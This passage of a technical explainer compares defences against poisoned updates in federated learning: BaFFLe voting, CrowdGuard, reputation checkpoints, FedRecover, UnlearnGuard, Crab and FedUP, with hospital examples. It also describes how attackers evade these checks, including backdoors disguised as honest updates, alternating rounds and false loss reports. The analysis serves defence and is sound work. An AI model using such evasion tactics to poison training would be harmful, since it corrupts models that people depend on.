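4. It computes a local outlier factor for the latest change. This is about 1 if the change lies as close to its nearest neighbours as they lie to theirs, and higher if it is more isolated. If the factor exceeds the average for the last few accepted models, the validator votes against the candidate.
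5. If at least $q$ validators vote against it, the coordinator discards the candidate and keeps the old model.

Checking each class separately can reveal changes that don't show up in overall accuracy. Suppose a validator has 200 pictures, 20 of them cars. If the candidate misclassifies four more cars and four fewer of the other pictures, its overall accuracy is unchanged, but its error rate on cars has risen by 20 percentage points.

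The validators don't need to know the trigger. Andreina and colleagues expected that teaching a model to label some cars as birds would also change its answers on ordinary cars. An attacker can tune its update to avoid these changes on its own pictures, but it can't see the validators'.

The tests used small photographs (CIFAR-10) spread over 100 participants and handwritten digits spread over 3,550. One attacker tried to make the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, or to relabel a whole class of digits. No validator held any pictures with the backdoor. With a history of 20 models and $q = 5$, the validators caught every attack on a mature model. They wrongly rejected 2 to 3% of clean candidates in the photograph test and none in the digit test. When the coordinator ran the same check alone on its small share of the photographs, it wrongly rejected 11 to 19% of clean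 candidates.

BaFFLe's results depended heavily on the length of the history. With ten earlier models instead of 20, it missed every attack on the digit model. With 30, it missed 20 to 60% of the attacks on the photograph model, depending on how much of the data the validators held.

The threshold $q$ has to be larger than the number of malicious validators, who could otherwise veto every candidate by lying. It also can't exceed the number of honest validators who notice an attack. In the worst case, about half of the validators missed an attack designed to evade the check. Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe could then still tolerate three malicious validators out of ten. Of the seven honest ones, three or four would notice the attack, while $q$ has to be at least four. With $q$ at four, the attack would get through if only three noticed, and a single honest vote against a clean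 candidate would let the malicious validators veto it.

### Later tests of BaFFLe

Other researchers got much worse results. *CrowdGuard* (2022) gave BaFFLe 30 rounds without attacks to build its history. The attacker then trained a backdoored model to resemble an honest one, and the backdoor worked 80% of the time. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) tested BaFFLe on three image datasets and two text datasets. When four of ten participants were malicious and attacked round after round, BaFFLe lowered the backdoor's success rate by about 25 percentage points on average, but the rate stayed above 45%.

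Both papers compare BaFFLe with their own methods, and the 2025 test used conditions unfavourable to BaFFLe. The image models trained for only 20 rounds, whereas Andreina and colleagues started from a mature model. The history was ten models long, the length that had failed on digits. But an attacker can choose unfavourable conditions. The original 100% detection rate is best read as a result against one attacker and with a mature model.

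CrowdGuard also uses participants as validators, but they test each submitted model separately, inside a trusted execution environment that keeps the models private. They examine every layer of the network, because an attacker will try hardest to make the final output look normal. In the paper's experiments, CrowdGuard classified every model correctly except in the first round of training, when it accepted everything. Testing 20 models took about 30 seconds. The method needs protected hardware at the coordinator and the validators, which is more realistic for hospitals than for phones.

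### Voting under secure aggregation

BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because it uses only the combined model, which the participants receive anyway. The validators keep their data and report only their votes to the coordinator.

Rejecting a combined model discards the honest updates too and doesn't identify the attacker. If five of 100 participants are malicious and the coordinator draws ten per round, about 42% of rounds include at least one attacker. If ten hospitals all take part in every round, one persistent attacker among them could stop the training altogether.

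Sending the history also takes bandwidth. With a 10-megabyte model, each validator downloads about 200 megabytes, which Andreina and colleagues expect compression to cut to 20. To save time, their implementation has each round's participants vote on the previous round's model just before they start training. Some may therefore already be training from a bad model when the coordinator counts the votes.

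### Restoring the last approved model

*Fast, Private, and Protected* describes a simpler check, which also works under secure aggregation:

1. The coordinator draws nine participants, favouring those with a good reputation. Each tests the current model on its own data and reports the loss.
2. The coordinator averages the reports. If the average is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, it restores that model, which it has saved as a checkpoint.
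3. It then multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in the bad round by 0.85. After a good round, it multiplies by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
4. It picks the six participants with the highest losses to train next, because the model has most to learn from their data.

Later rounds distinguish the attacker from the honest participants penalised with it, because the attacker is present in every bad round and an honest participant is present in only some. In tests with 12 participants, one of whom sent random noise or reversed updates, the attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while the honest participants' reputations stayed at 0.85 or higher. The model reached about 80% accuracy, as it did without an attack, while plain averaging failed.

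A more patient attacker could keep its reputation despite the penalty by alternating good and bad rounds, because one good round makes up for one bad round (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02). It could also raise the loss by 20% in each of five rounds. Every model would pass the test, but the final loss would be about 2.5 times the original. Also comparing each candidate with an older checkpoint would catch this gradual increase.

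Another weakness is that participants can lie in their reports. If eight participants truthfully report a loss of 1 and the ninth falsely reports 4, the average is 1.33 and the coordinator discards a good model. The same lie would get the attacker picked to train in the next round. Using the median instead of the average would make wrongly discarded models a much less serious problem, but not the attacker's selection. The method also can't detect a backdoor that doesn't change the ordinary loss, and the paper leaves backdoors to future work.

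### A hospital quarantined in round 80

These checks cover one round at a time, but a coordinator may discover a bad participant much later. Suppose one of ten hospitals training a model joins in round 10, and in round 80 the coordinator learns that it has been sending poisoned updates. Quarantining the hospital blocks its future updates, but the model still contains those from the previous 70 rounds.

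The coordinator can subtract the hospital's past contributions, but this can introduce an error because the other hospitals have been reacting to them. Suppose the model is a single number, currently at its best value of 1. The bad hospital moves it to 0.5, and in the next round the honest hospitals move it back to 1. If the coordinator now removes the original change of −0.5, the model ends up at 1.5. *FedTrident* (2026), a system for classifying road conditions, uses subtraction as an approximation. It notes that the error is smaller if the coordinator acts early, so the error could be large after 70 rounds.

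The coordinator could instead go back to the model from round 9. This takes no training, and the round 9 model is certain to be free of the hospital's influence, whenever the attack started. But it lacks 70 rounds of training by the nine honest hospitals. If the bad hospital had been a member from the start, the only safe checkpoint would be the untrained model.

To recover the lost work, the nine hospitals can train again from round 9. Repeating 70 rounds requires 9 × 70 = 630 local training runs. The resulting model should be about as good as if the bad hospital had never joined, provided the nine still have their data and none of them is malicious.

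### How FedRecover estimates the missing updates

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this training. The coordinator keeps every model and update from the original run and uses them to estimate what the honest participants would send in the new run.

It can't simply replay the old updates, because they were right for the old models. In a test on handwritten digits by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, replaying them gave error rates of 85 to 90%, where guessing would give about 90%. Retraining gave 5 to 7%. FedRecover therefore corrects each old update for the difference between the two models:

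$$\hat{g}_t^i = \bar{g}_t^i + H_t^i\,(\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$$

Here $\bar{w}_t$ is the old model in round $t$, $\hat{w}_t$ is the recovered one, and $\bar{g}_t^i$ is the gradient that participant $i$ sent in the old run. The coordinator moves the model in the opposite direction to the gradient. The Hessian $H_t^i$ is a matrix that describes how the participant's gradient changes with the weights.

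For a model with one weight and a loss of $(w-1)^2$, the gradient is $2(w-1)$ and $H$ is 2. If the old model was at 0.5, the participant sent −1. If the recovered model is at 0.8, the estimate is −1 + 2 × 0.3 = −0.4, which equals the gradient the participant would compute at 0.8.

For a neural network, $H$ is far too large to compute, since a model with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. FedRecover approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard method that looks at how gradients changed when the weights changed in earlier rounds. The errors can build up, so participants still do some real training:

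1. The coordinator removes the malicious participants and restarts from the initial model.
2. For the first 20 rounds, the remaining participants train as usual, which gives L-BFGS real gradients to work with.
3. After that, the coordinator estimates their updates and combines them with the original aggregation rule.
4. Every tenth round, everyone trains for real. The coordinator also asks a participant for a real update whenever the estimate contains an unusually large number.
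5. Everyone trains for real in the last five rounds.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both cut its success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits. FedRecover needed 88% less training and communication from participants than full retraining did.

That saving depends on the length of the run. The digit experiments lasted 2,000 rounds, of which about 222 needed real training. In the hospital example, FedRecover could start from round 9, because everything before round 10 is clean. At least 20 + 4 + 5 = 29 of the 70 rounds would need real training, which comes to at least 261 training runs instead of 630, a saving of at most 59%.

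Hospitals may also do more training per round than the participants in these tests, who by default processed one small batch of examples. After several passes over the data, an update is no longer a single gradient, so the estimate would presumably be less accurate. More training per round also makes retraining more attractive if communication is the main constraint. When participants processed 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation.

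### If detection missed some attackers

FedRecover needs a list of malicious participants, and the list may be wrong. Cao and colleagues varied the share of attackers that detection missed and let those attackers continue during the recovery. FedRecover stayed about as accurate as retraining, except with plain averaging when detection missed 40% or more of the attackers. It also stayed about as accurate when detection wrongly removed up to half of the honest participants. But retraining used the same faulty list, and attackers who remain can damage the model under either method, so the comparison shows only that estimating updates adds little further harm.

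Attackers can also target the recovery itself. Wang and colleagues designed BadUnlearn, in which the remaining attackers send updates that pull the new model back towards the poisoned one. According to the paper, this defeats existing recovery methods, including FedRecover.

Their defence, UnlearnGuard, compares each estimated update with the participant's stored ones. If the estimate is further from the stored updates than they are from one another, the coordinator asks for a real update instead. A second version compares directions, but the condition as printed would accept an estimate that points the opposite way, so the inequality is probably reversed. Wang and colleagues report that UnlearnGuard withstood the attack, but they tested it only on handwritten digits. Their proof also assumes that detection has already caught every attacker, which rules out the situation that BadUnlearn exploits.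 An undetected attacker who is asked for a real update will send a malicious one, so the coordinator still needs a robust aggregation rule.

### Recovery with less history

Removing a participant's influence from a trained model is called federated unlearning, and several newer methods try to do it with less storage or training. Crab, the system described in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), keeps records only of the rounds in which the model changed most and of the participants who influenced those rounds most. It then returns to the latest stored model that the attackers had not affected much. In the example, this might be round 20 instead of round 9. This saves storage and training, but the model it restarts from may contain traces of the attack.

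*FedUP* (2025) needs only the model weights from the last round before unlearning. The coordinator prunes the model, removing selected weights, without the participants' help. The paper reports successful unlearning on two datasets, much faster than earlier methods, as long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious. This would suit a federation that has kept no history, though a hospital might want evidence from medical data before relying on it.

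*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) also aims to avoid retraining. Like the others, its method starts after a detector has identified the malicious participants, so better unlearning doesn't make up for poor detection.

### What the registry has to keep

A model registry that links updates to versions tells the coordinator which rounds are affected, but each remedy needs more than that:

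| Remedy | What the coordinator must have kept | Training runs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Return to round 9 | the round-9 model, and the round in which the hospital first contributed | 0 |
| Retrain from round 9 | the same, plus the training program and settings | 630 |
| Subtract the hospital's updates | its update and weight in every round | 0 |
| FedRecover | every model and every participant's update since round 10, plus the aggregation rule and settings | at least 261 |
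| Crab | selected models and updates | depends on the starting point |
| FedUP | the model weights from the last round | 0 for the unlearning itself |

Hashes aren't enough for any of these. For FedRecover, the coordinator has to store everyone's updates because it doesn't know in advance whom it will remove. The example has 700 updates, which take up about 25 gigabytes if each is a 35-megabyte adapter. Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 terabytes for a million participants who each join 100 rounds with a small image classifier.

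Secure aggregation rules out the normal forms of FedRecover and subtraction, because the coordinator can store only masked updates. The coordinator can still return to an old model or retrain, because both need only combined models.

If the coordinator stores readable updates, someone who breaks into the server after training could get all of them, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Deleting updates after a fixed time reduces this risk but also limits what the coordinator can repair. If it keeps updates for 30 rounds, then in round 80 it has none from before round 50.

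Keeping every combined model and retraining when necessary seems sensible for a small hospital federation. Old combined models reveal little that the members haven't already seen, and 630 training runs are practical if each takes minutes. FedRecover makes more sense for long runs on weak devices, provided their owners let the operator store their updates.

### Release to users

Recovering the working model doesn't repair copies that users already have. If the operator released the round-60 model, it also has to withdraw that release, so the registry should record which round each release came from.

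Avent and colleagues describe manual quality checks and live comparisons for models trained on phones. Both can reveal faults that the training metrics missed, such as poor suggestions from a keyboard, but they would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

A staged release limits how many people receive a bad model before someone notices. It helps less when the problem takes 70 rounds to discover, because the release may have reached everyone by then. The operator then needs a clean version to replace it. In the example, every release from round 10 onward is suspect, so the operator can either go back to a model from round 9 or earlier or wait for the recovered one.
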